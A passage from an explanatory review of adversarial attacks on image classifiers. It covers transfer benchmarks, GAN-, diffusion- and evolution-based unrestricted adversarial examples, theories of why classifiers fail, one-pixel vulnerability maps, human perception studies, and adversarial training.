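The defence comes from Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), who trained ImageNet classifiers at perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 in *Fast is better than free*. A comparable ResNet-50 in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) mislabelled 39.8% of unaltered images. If the benchmark's model makes mistakes about as often, LTP's score of 41.1% means that the attack added little more than one percentage point. I-FGSM, which hardly transfers to other models, scored 39.7%, which also suggests that the model would make most of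 these errors without an attack.

Nakka and Salzmann's test supports this reading. Their ResNet-50 trained on PGD images mislabelled 53.7% of unaltered pictures, and LTP raised its error rate by only 3.3 points at 16/255. Ordinary mistakes have little effect on the benchmark's targeted results, because they rarely produce the attacker's chosen label. In those tests, the three targeted generators succeeded on 0.1% to 0.2% of images against the adversarially trained model.

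These low rates do not mean that the defence withstands a budget of 16/255. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, ten steps of white-box PGD at only 4/255 cut the ResNet-50's accuracy from 60.2% to 32.8%. The rates may be low because the generators learned from the wrong kind of surrogate. Naseer and colleagues found that as training went on, their perturbations transferred better to ordinary networks but worse to adversarially trained ones. They concluded that the two kinds of network rely on different features.

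DRA reached 70.8% against the same model, about 31 points above the estimated error rate on unaltered images. DRA first retrains the surrogate so that its gradients align with the distribution of real images in each class, then attacks that surrogate. Wang and colleagues did not test combinations of attacks, so the benchmark does not show whether an LTP generator trained against DRA's surrogate would do as well.

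### Models outside the benchmark

The benchmark includes no vision-language models such as CLIP, which can classify a picture by choosing the caption that fits it best. Wang and colleagues review attacks on these models separately, without reporting success rates, and suggest that perturbations transfer because the models place pictures and text in similar shared spaces. LTP's results on image classifiers are therefore weak evidence about its effect on CLIP.

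Cox and Bunzel argue that a developer cannot test a model against every possible surrogate, and propose choosing some that resemble it and some that do not. They suggest CKA thresholds of about 0.55 for similar networks and 0.35 for dissimilar ones, but report no experiment with this procedure. DRA suggests that similar architecture is not enough to choose surrogates by, since its surrogate was a ResNet-50 like the others but trained differently. A developer who tested an adversarially trained classifier only with ordinary surrogates would probably underestimate the risk.

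## Can generative models make new images that fool a classifier?

An attacker doesn't have to start from an existing photograph. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give the example of a stop sign. An attacker could put stickers on a real sign, but could also manufacture a new one in a different font or size, which drivers would still read as a stop sign. If a classifier misread it, the sign would be an unrestricted adversarial example. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ the label people would give to image $x$, and $f(x)$ the classifier's label. The unrestricted adversarial examples are then

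$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

The definition doesn't require an original image or limit how much one can be changed. It therefore includes every perturbed photograph that fools the classifier and still looks realistic, as well as every unaltered photograph that the classifier gets wrong. In practice, the attacker struggles to stay inside $\mathcal{O}$ because almost all combinations of pixel values look like noise. A trained generator helps because it turns most latent vectors into realistic pictures, so the attacker can search latent vectors instead of pixel values.

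### Searching around a photograph's latent vector

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted adversarial images whose changes a person could interpret, such as a thicker pen stroke. They start from a real picture $x$, so they need its latent vector, but a GAN only runs from vectors to pictures. They therefore train a second network, the inverter $I$, to run the other way. Its training reduces the difference between a picture $x$ and its reconstruction $G(I(x))$, and also the difference between a random vector $z$ and $I(G(z))$. The attack then looks for the nearest vector whose picture gets a different label:

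$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \|z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(z)) \neq f(x)$$

The simpler of their two searches works like this:

1. Run the inverter on the picture to get the starting vector $I(x)$.
2. Draw 5,000 random vectors within a small distance of it.
3. Turn each vector into a picture and submit the pictures to the classifier.
4. If any label changes, return the picture whose vector is closest to the start.
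5. Otherwise widen the distance by 0.01 and go back to step 2.

This is a decision-based attack, and it works even on a random forest, a classifier made of decision trees that has no gradients. But if the nearest successful vector is 1.6 away, the search needs about 160 rounds, or 800,000 queries. The other search starts with a wide range and narrows it, which is about four times faster.

On MNIST, the generator's input vectors have 64 numbers, while each digit image has 784 pixels. A search over these vectors made the network LeNet classify a 5 as a 3 by dimming the 5's vertical stroke. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) would have covered the digit in faint noise, from which a person can learn little about what the network responds to.

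Zhao and colleagues also propose the distance $\|z^* - I(x)\|$ as a measure of robustness that needs no labelled test images. Over 100 test digits, it averaged 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet with 98.71%. Across 80 classifiers, the more accurate ones generally had larger distances. But a perfect classifier would change its label only when the digit itself had changed, so the search would end far from $I(x)$ and return a real digit of another class. Part of LeNet's larger distance may therefore come from images in which the digit had begun to change.

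The test on photographs of churches and towers has the same problem. To turn a "church" into a "tower", the search narrowed the building, sharpened its roof, or changed a tree into a tower. Many people would also call the resulting picture a tower. The classifier was also only 71.3% accurate before the search changed any images.

Random sampling is a slow way to search a latent space when the attacker has gradients. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) uses gradient descent instead and reports perceptually smaller changes than an earlier GAN search on 128 × 128 pixel images.

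### Fixing the class and searching for a picture

Song and colleagues begin with no picture at all. They use a conditional GAN, whose generator $g(z, y)$ receives a label $y$ along with the latent vector $z$ and draws a picture of that class. Their version trains an extra classifier $c$ alongside the generator to check that the pictures match their labels. The attacker fixes the label at, say, "3" and looks for a vector whose picture the target classifier $f$ calls an "8". The search is white-box and minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

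$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f\big(y_{target} \mid g(z, y_{source})\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\; 0\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c\big(y_{source} \mid g(z, y_{source})\big)$$

The first term pushes the target classifier towards the wrong label. The second keeps each of the $m$ numbers in the vector near its value in a random starting point $z^0$, so that different starts lead to different pictures. The third favours images that the extra classifier still assigns to the intended class.

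Suppose one vector produces a clear 3, to which $f$ gives probability 0.90 for "8" and $c$ gives 0.90 for "3". The first and third terms are then 0.11 each. Another vector produces a picture that looks like an 8, so $f$ gives 0.99 for "8" and $c$ gives 0.05 for "3". The first term falls to 0.01, but the third rises to 3.00, so with equal weights the search selects the clear 3. This works only if $c$ doesn't make the same mistakes as $f$, which Song and colleagues assume.

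In a second version of the attack, the search may also add a small perturbation to the generated picture.

Song and colleagues first attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation below a given size can change the label. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the proofs guaranteed that an attacker could fool the first classifier on at most 35.0% of digits and the second on at most 5.8%. The team produced 1,000 misclassified pictures for each digit and paid online workers to label them. The workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the pictures made against the first classifier and 88.8% of those made against the second.

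These percentages and the certified ones measure different things. The proofs cover a fixed set of digits, while the attack figures give the share of valid pictures among those that already fooled the classifier. So the experiment shows that many valid pictures of this kind exist, but not how hard they are to find. Song and colleagues add that the defences are not broken, because the proofs never covered new images.

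They then attacked adversarially trained classifiers, this time choosing in advance which wrong label the classifier should give. The table compares their success rates with PGD's. PGD's task was easier because any wrong label counted as a success, but it could make only small changes to an image.

| Classifier | PGD | Latent search | Latent search with small perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
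| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA (faces, male or female) | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The pictures didn't carry over well to other models. When Song and colleagues tested a normally trained network of the same architecture on the valid MNIST pictures that had fooled the adversarially trained one, it labelled 95.1% of them correctly. The pictures were therefore mostly clear digits, and the search had found weaknesses specific to the network it targeted. With a perturbation of up to 0.3 added, the normally trained network's accuracy fell to 78.3%.

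PGD can also beat a certified defence if it is allowed larger changes, so Song and colleagues increased the allowed change until PGD succeeded about as often as their search. They then asked people to pick the synthetic image from a pair in which the other was real. For the two classifiers, people identified the PGD images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the generated images 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. The generated digits were harder to detect, but people still did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

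### Training the generator to make only such pictures

Song and colleagues' search starts afresh for every picture. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, move the work into training, as AdvGAN does for perturbations. They first train an ordinary conditional GAN. They then copy its generator and continue training the copy, $G_{att}$, against the target classifier, while the original, $G_{orig}$, stays fixed. The copy's loss is

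$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[H\big(f(G_{att}(z,y)),\, y_t\big)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\|G_{orig}(z,y) + \rho - G_{att}(z,y)\|_2\big]$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy with the wrong label $y_t$ and $\rho$ is a little random noise. The first term makes the classifier err. The second keeps each picture close to what the original generator would have drawn from the same vector and label.

Once trained, AT-GAN can turn almost any random vector into a picture that fools the classifier. On four MNIST networks trained on PGD images, it succeeded in 90.0% to 99.7% of attempts, compared with 44.5% to 87.8% for Song and colleagues' search and 5.9% to 81.1% for PGD. Excluding the time to train both generators, AT-GAN made 1,000 pictures in 0.2 seconds, while the search took at least two and a half minutes.

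Wang and colleagues call the results "non-constrained", which is too strong. The second term ties every picture to one from the original generator, and they acknowledge that with a very large $\beta$ the method becomes much like an ordinary perturbation attack on generated pictures. Their success rates also assume that the label given to the generator is the true one. Their evidence of realism consists of sample images, a few of which they mark as unrealistic, and a two-dimensional map in which the classes stay separate.

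### Evolution inside the latent space

Evolutionary search works well with GANs because a latent vector is a short list of numbers. For a vector of 100 numbers, the covariance matrix has only 10,000 entries, so CMA-ES can use the full matrix, which is impractical for an ImageNet picture. The search also can't drift into noise, because every candidate passes through the generator before it reaches the classifier.

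Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) described an early attack on fingerprint readers in *DeepMasterPrints*. They trained a GAN on real fingerprints and used CMA-ES to search its latent vectors. A vector's fitness was the number of different people whose prints a recogniser matched to the generated one. An attacker can try a print that matches many people on many accounts, like a common password. They report that their print matched far more often than earlier artificial prints, and they named the approach latent variable evolution. Every match is an error because the generated print belongs to nobody, whereas a generated digit or photograph may really belong to the class that the classifier assigns.

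Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, applied the idea to MNIST and CIFAR-10. They evolved latent vectors of 100 and 80 numbers with a genetic algorithm, using crossover and random mutation, and gave the generator a fixed class $k$. Their better fitness function is

$$f_2 = 1 - |p_1 - p_2| + 1 - c_k$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the classifier's two highest probabilities and $c_k$ is the probability of the intended class. An alternative, $f_1 = 1 - p_1$, simply rewards low confidence. The table shows both for three invented pictures of a 3.

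| Classifier's answer | P(3) | P(9) | P(8) | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly correct | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Torn between two wrong digits | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.96 |

Both functions rank a narrowly correct answer above a confident mistake, which is odd for an attack. The classifier still made many confident mistakes during the searches. With $f_2$, it mislabelled 108,399 pictures of a 3, 22,976 of them with confidence above 90%.

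Nesmachnow and Toutouh report success rates of up to 35% on MNIST and 75% on CIFAR-10. These are shares of all the pictures generated during the search, so a population that settles around one successful vector adds many near-copies to the count. The rates therefore can't be compared with those of attacks that try each photograph once. Nesmachnow and Toutouh also report no figure for random latent vectors, which would show how often the classifier gets this GAN's pictures wrong without any search.

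Evolution found 523,273 misclassified digits, 28% more than the 410,017 found by a local search that used the same number of evaluations and restarted whenever it got stuck. For objects, evolution found about 2.99 million misclassified images and the local search found 2.19 million, a gain of 36%. The published gains of 21.6% and 26.7% are smaller because they are percentages of evolution's own count. Evolution's advantage is moderate, and restarting may have given the local search a more varied set of pictures.

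### From GANs to diffusion models and autoencoders

More recent attacks often replace the GAN with part of a diffusion model, which learns to make a picture by removing noise in many small steps. DiffAttack, one of the generation-based attacks in the February 2026 benchmark, uses such a model to alter a photograph so that it still looks natural but misleads a surrogate classifier.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses only the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, without the noise-removing steps. An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses a picture into a latent code and a decoder network that rebuilds the picture from it. The attack, LTA, encodes a photograph and changes the code over 150 gradient steps to raise the surrogate's loss. At each step it averages the loss over four randomly resized and cropped copies, so that the change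 survives ordinary preprocessing. It adds a penalty for any pixel value that moves more than 16/255 from the original, and every ten steps it slightly blurs the change to the code.

Both attacks begin with a real photograph, so they are closer to Zhao and colleagues' method than to Song and colleagues'. Shaar and colleagues compared them with two attacks that work on pixels, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The first column of the table averages results across eight networks other than ResNet-50. The last column comes from a study in which eight people saw 50 images from each attack and judged whether each image was original or modified.

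| Attack | Eight other networks | ViT-B/16 | Adversarially trained models | Judged original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTA | 88.7% | 71.3% | 57.6% | 19.0% |
| DiffAttack | 45.9% | 29.4% | 46.5% | 57.0% |
| P2FA (pixels) | 81.3% | 39.4% | 44.8% | 11.5% |
| GI-FGSM (pixels) | 46.2% | 15.7% | 40.9% | 19.2% |

People judged 91.5% of untouched photographs to be original, so even DiffAttack's images were noticeably different. LTA's images transferred much better but were about as easy to spot as GI-FGSM's. Shaar and colleagues attribute the transfer to the decoder, which turns small changes to the code into smooth, broad changes to the picture. Different networks probably respond more similarly to these broad changes than to fine noise.

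However, some of LTA's advantage comes from making larger changes. The penalty discourages altering pixel values by more than 16/255 but doesn't forbid it. A picture that stays within that limit must score at least 24.0 decibels on PSNR, a standard measure of similarity to the original (higher means closer). LTA's pictures averaged 22.3, a typical change of about 20 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. Encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack already lowers its score to 26.0. When Shaar and colleagues removed the blurring and the other additions, transfer rose to 96.8% and PSNR fell to 19.9.

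LTA also isn't the strongest transfer attack. OPS, which Shaar and colleagues didn't test, fooled ViT more often in the February 2026 benchmark than LTA did with the same surrogate.

### Who decides what the picture shows?

When an attacker changes each pixel of a cat photograph by a few steps, we can assume that it still shows a cat. A generated image has no original to take its label from. The attacker knows which class the generator was meant to produce, but the image may show something else, and searching for images that fool the classifier makes this much more likely.

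Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit in 1% of its pictures, and a classifier mislabels 0.5% of the pictures that show the right digit. Out of 10,000 random pictures, about 100 show the wrong digit, and a good classifier labels nearly all of those by the digit they show. It mislabels about 50 of the rest. An attacker who collects every picture whose label differs from the requested digit gets about 150, and two thirds of them are the generator's mistakes. That share grows as the classifier improves.

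Song and colleagues made the most careful use of human raters to check generated images. Five workers labelled each picture or marked it as showing no class, and the majority vote counted. On real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the true label. On the generated digits that fooled the two certified classifiers, the majority disagreed with the intended class 13.4% and 11.2% of the time. For attacks without added perturbations on adversarially trained classifiers, the disagreement rate ranged from 8.9% on faces to 15.8% on house numbers.

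Rejection rates differed widely between digits. Workers rejected 51.7% of the pictures meant to show a 1 for one certified classifier and 42.7% for the other, but fewer than 4% of those meant to show an 8. A 1 is a single stroke, so there may be few ways to change it enough to fool the classifier without turning it into something else. Some of the pictures that passed were probably ambiguous, because a majority of five workers can be as narrow as three to two. Having workers label random pictures from the same generator would show how much of the disagreement the search adds.

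The other studies offer much less evidence. Zhao and colleagues asked people about 20 digits and got 13 answers to each question. The pictures made against the random forest looked handwritten according to 88% of answers, and those made against LeNet according to 71%. They did not ask people which digit they saw. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes to the latent vector preserve the class, and that they saw cases where it seemed to change. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that all their images were recognisable to the human eye, but describe no raters. Their searches produced several million pictures, far more than anyone could have checked by eye.

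Their rates of 35% and 75%, and AT-GAN's rates above 90%, are therefore upper limits on how often these attacks really succeed. If people rejected AT-GAN's pictures about as often as they rejected Song and colleagues', its success rate would still be around 80%. But it could be lower, because AT-GAN changes the generator itself and has no extra classifier to keep its pictures in the intended class.

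## What do these attacks show about why classifiers fail?

Researchers have proposed three main causes of adversarial errors. Networks may respond almost linearly to their many inputs, rely on patterns that people ignore, or give confident answers far from their training data. These causes can act together, and the attacks provide evidence for each one in some errors but not in others.

### Thousands of small changes

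Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity is the main cause. As with the universal perturbation against a linear classifier, small changes to many values add up. An attacker who moves each of the $n$ values in an image by the full L-infinity budget ε, in the most damaging direction, changes the classifier's weighted total by

$$\varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, random changes typically move the total by only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. For a CIFAR-10 image the attacker's change is therefore about √3072, or 55, times as effective, which fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes.

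Adversarial images also fool linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and adversarial perturbations with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also gradually increased the size of a perturbation to one digit and plotted a deep network's scores. The scores changed almost linearly with the perturbation's size, and the network gave wrong labels over a wide range of sizes.

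Goodfellow and colleagues used the same idea to explain transfer, suggesting that deep networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task. To test this, they made adversarial digits against a deep network and gave them to two simpler models: a linear one and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to images close to patterns it has learned. When the linear model also made a mistake, it chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. They concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant part of the mistakes the models share, but not all of them.

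But high dimension can't be the whole explanation, because a larger picture also gives the classifier more evidence for the right answer. A linear classifier is fragile when it spreads its weight over many values that each carry little evidence, so that small changes to all of them together outweigh the evidence in the picture.

Linearity does not fully explain why other attacks work. Against ResNet-50, a ten-step gradient attack succeeded about twice as often as a one-step attack, but the two would do equally well if the network were linear across the whole range of allowed perturbations. The one-pixel attack is even harder to explain by linearity, because it makes one large change instead of thousands of small ones.

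### Patterns that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many perturbations work because they contain real evidence for the wrong class, in a form that people don't use. They define a feature as any number $f(x)$ computed from an image. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful but not robust when

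$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right] > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right] < 0$$

where $\delta$ is any perturbation within the budget. Suppose a faint texture scores 0.1 on average for dogs and −0.1 for cats, and an attacker can shift the score by 0.3. The texture helps to classify ordinary photographs, but the attacker can turn a dog's score into −0.2.

Their main experiment tested whether perturbations contain such features:

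1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, choose a class at random and make a small perturbation until the classifier gives that label.
3. Store the altered picture under the new label, although to a person it still shows the original object.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these mislabelled pictures alone.
5. Test the new network on unaltered test photographs with their correct labels.

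A network trained on the new set labelled 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, although the set's labels look random to a person. Labels that really were random would have given little better than 10%, and a network trained on the original pictures scored 95.3%. In a harder version, the new label was always the next class in the list, so every altered dog was labelled "frog". Accuracy was still 43.7%, although a network that learned from the visible animals would have labelled test dogs as frogs. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs.

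This doesn't show that all adversarial perturbations contain such patterns, because some exploit mistakes peculiar to one network. In a published reply, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. Training a new network on them in the same way taught it much less about ordinary photographs.

Baluja and Fischer's network drew part of a soccer ball to get the label "soccer ball", a feature that a person would also recognise. In contrast, the pictures that Song and colleagues found by searching a GAN's latent vectors mostly failed to fool a second network of the same architecture, which suggests they exploited peculiarities of the first.

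### Confidence far from the training data

Fooling images are far from the photographs in the training set. A linear classifier's score keeps growing as an image moves further in the direction of the weights, so the classifier can be most confident about images unlike any it was trained on. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with random noise, counting any answer above 50% confidence as an error.

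| Classifier | Data it learned | Errors on noise | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Linear classifier | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Deep convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the task did not require the evolutionary search used by Nguyen and colleagues, except perhaps on ImageNet. However, about two thirds of the noise values in their MNIST test lie outside the range from 0 to 1 allowed for pixel values, so the test overstates what an attacker could submit. The noise also produced only some labels. Almost half of the deep network's errors on MNIST were 5s, and none were 8s. To get a chosen label on CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient step to the noise, which worked in 75.3% of attempts on average.

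The RBF network was resistant because its confidence drops as inputs move away from the patterns it learned. It misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. It was also a much weaker classifier, and deeper versions that resisted perturbations were hard to train. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that designing networks to be easy to train also makes them easy to fool.

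A classifier can also fail by keeping the same answer when it should change it. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) presents gradient attacks that greatly change an image without changing the model's answer. Distance from the training data helps explain these errors and fooling images, but it does little to explain why changing each pixel value by a few steps matters so much in one direction and not in another.

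### What search and generators add

Evolutionary search finds adversarial images without using the network's gradient, so they are unlikely to be an accident of gradient-based methods. Su and colleagues point out that differential evolution doesn't need an objective that is differentiable, or even known. GenAttack succeeded against a network that rounds its inputs, where the gradient is almost always zero. The errors therefore lie in how the classifier responds to images and don't depend on the attacker's access to gradients.

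Generators add evidence that many errors follow a pattern, because a generator can fool a classifier on new photographs only if similar changes work on many of them. CDTP and LTP perturbations can also fool networks that the generators never trained against, which fits the idea that networks learn similar fragile features. However, generators have difficulty learning irregular errors, so their success doesn't show how many errors are regular.

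### Maps of sensitive pixels

An attack that changes every pixel value shows little about which parts of an image affect the classifier's label. A one-pixel attack can show this, because any change in the label must come from that pixel.

In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su took successful attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures and made the same colour change at a different pixel. On ResNet, the change still worked 31.3% of the time at one of the eight neighbouring pixels, but only 3.1% of the time at a random pixel. On LeNet, an older and simpler network, the figures were 33.1% and 4.9%. Vargas and Su concluded that the vulnerable area is a small patch that the network's filters process together, not an individual pixel.

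They also traced the pixel's effect through ResNet by subtracting each layer's output for the altered picture from its output for the original. The difference spread from one point to more than a quarter of the last layer's map. But changes that failed to alter the label often spread just as widely. In one such case, the network's confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. The spread explains how a single pixel can reach the final layer, but not why only some pixels change the label.

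An ordinary one-pixel search finds few weak pixels because its population gathers around the best one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, adapted differential evolution to find many at once, and the survey by Dong and colleagues cites their work as an example of search for varied attacks. They divide each candidate's fitness $F_i$ by a measure of how crowded its position is:

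$$F'_i = \frac{F_i}{\sum_j \mathrm{sh}(d_{ij})}, \qquad \mathrm{sh}(d) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the pixels of candidates $i$ and $j$, and $\gamma$ is 4 pixels on CIFAR-10. Suppose two candidates, each with a fitness of 0.9, are one pixel apart. Each one's fitness is divided by 1.75, which is 1 for itself plus 0.75 for its neighbour, and falls to 0.51. A candidate on its own with a fitness of 0.6 keeps that fitness and now ranks above both.

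The table compares this search with ten pooled runs of the original one-pixel attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. A pixel is weak if changing it alone can change the label.

| | ResNet-18 | Network in network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with a weak pixel, new search | 28.4% | 32.6% | 60.2% |
| Pictures with a weak pixel, ten original runs | 27.2% | 32.0% | 58.4% |
| Weak pixels per such picture, new search | 37.3 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
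| Weak pixels per such picture, ten original runs | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Share of weak pixels in the background, new search | 29.2% | 39.6% | 34.7% |

More than 60% of the affected pictures had at least one weak pixel in the background, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the networks rely too much on scenery. That reliance may also explain why one pixel turns ships into airplanes more easily than the reverse, since the pixels that work are often in the background, and many ship pictures show sky while few airplane pictures show sea. But Zhao and colleagues don't report how much of each picture is background. If it covers half the area, a 29% to 40% share of the weak pixels would mean they are less common there than on the object. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) had already confined the one-pixel search to the foreground or the background.

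The maps differ greatly between networks. Any two of the three networks shared 5.4% to 7.9% of their weak pixels, not much more than the 2% to 4% that two random sets of 40 pixels would share. One-pixel errors therefore look largely specific to each network, unlike the errors that generators exploit.

Adversarial training cut the share of ResNet-18 pictures with a weak pixel from 28.4% to 14.0%, and a variant called TRADES cut it to 9.7%. About half of the remaining weak pixels were in the background, so the training seems to have reduced sensitivity on the object more than around it.

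### What a success or a failure proves

A successful attack shows that an error exists, but not how often such errors occur in ordinary use. A faulty camera pixel is more like the random pixels Vargas and Su tested than the pixels their attack chose. Their attack on ResNet worked for 33% of pictures. When they moved the successful changes to random pixels, 3.1% still worked, or about 1% of all pictures. The risk from a faulty pixel is probably even lower, because the attack had chosen the most damaging colour.

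A successful attack also doesn't show why the classifier failed, since the same wrong label can come from a fragile feature, a quirk of one network or a large linear response. Lin et al. (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, sort the changes made by attacks that alter only a few pixels into "obscuring noise" and "leading noise". The names suggest that the first hides the true class and the second points to a wrong one, which describes the effect of a change more than its cause.

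A failed search proves even less, because it can miss weaknesses that exist. Ten runs of the original one-pixel attack found one to three weak pixels in pictures where a better search found about 40. The better search may have missed some too, because testing every colour at every position of a CIFAR-10 picture would take about 17 billion queries. AlexNet also seemed to resist evolved noise until Gupta and colleagues allowed more queries.

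### Do people share any of these weaknesses?

If perturbations contain real but faint evidence for the wrong class, people might notice some of it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found that perturbations that transferred between many classifiers also made people choose the wrong label more often when they saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of one picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The effect is slight and appears when people must choose between two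 answers, whereas the same kind of change can make a network confidently wrong.

Adversarial training seems to bring networks somewhat closer to people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, review an earlier study of small images that an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one classified differently. People tended to agree with the adversarially trained network. When two adversarially trained networks disagreed, the images were often unrecognisable, so there was little basis for judging which network's categories were more human.

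Reznik and colleagues therefore used a GAN to keep the images recognisable. They took four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained at a budget of 4/255, and used CMA-ES to search the generator's inputs for pictures that one classifier labelled $A$ and another labelled $B$. The search minimised

$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x)$$

which is low only when both classifiers are confident in their different labels. This produced 1,008 pictures from eight classes, such as lions, race cars and container ships. Sixty people each saw 168 of them and chose between the two labels, so that ten people judged each picture.

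Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The four classifiers had to average 50%, because a person who agreed with one classifier in a pair disagreed with the other. However, no classifier did clearly better than the rest. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier matched them about 86% of the time.

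Seventeen other adversarially trained classifiers, which weren't used to make the pictures, give a fairer comparison. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap doesn't measure how often robust classifiers and people disagree about ordinary photographs, because the search selected pictures that robust classifiers disagreed about, and people had to choose one of two labels even if neither fitted.

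Across the 17 classifiers, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between robustness, measured as accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, and agreement with people, although 17 models are too few to rule out a modest link. Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer constant close to each training photograph, but gives no direct guidance about where one category should end and another begin further away.

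## How far does adversarial training protect, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training protects a classifier mainly against the kind and size of change used in training. It takes several times as long as standard training, and the classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training lowers a classifier's average loss over its training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

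$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is training. If the worst-case loss were close to zero for an image, no permitted perturbation could fool the classifier on it. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. On CIFAR-10, a training step works like this:

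1. Draw a batch of photographs with their labels.
2. Attack each photograph with seven PGD steps of 2/255, from a random start and within a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures with the true labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights would also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this because, at the exact worst perturbation, a tiny change in the weights changes the worst-case loss at the same rate as it changes the loss at that perturbation. The theorem assumes a smooth network and an exact maximum. Neither condition holds here, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

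A weaker attack in step 2 would save time, but the training may then fail to protect the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained with one-step FGSM at a large budget, the network learned to recognise the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. The size of the network also matters. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from ordinary images. The CIFAR-10 network that kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was ten times as wide as the standard design.

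### Trading accuracy for robustness

That wide network labelled 95.2% of unaltered photographs correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

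The natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across a decision boundary. For the network above, attacked with 20 steps of PGD, the natural error is 12.7% and the boundary error is 41.5%, which gives a total error of 54.2%.

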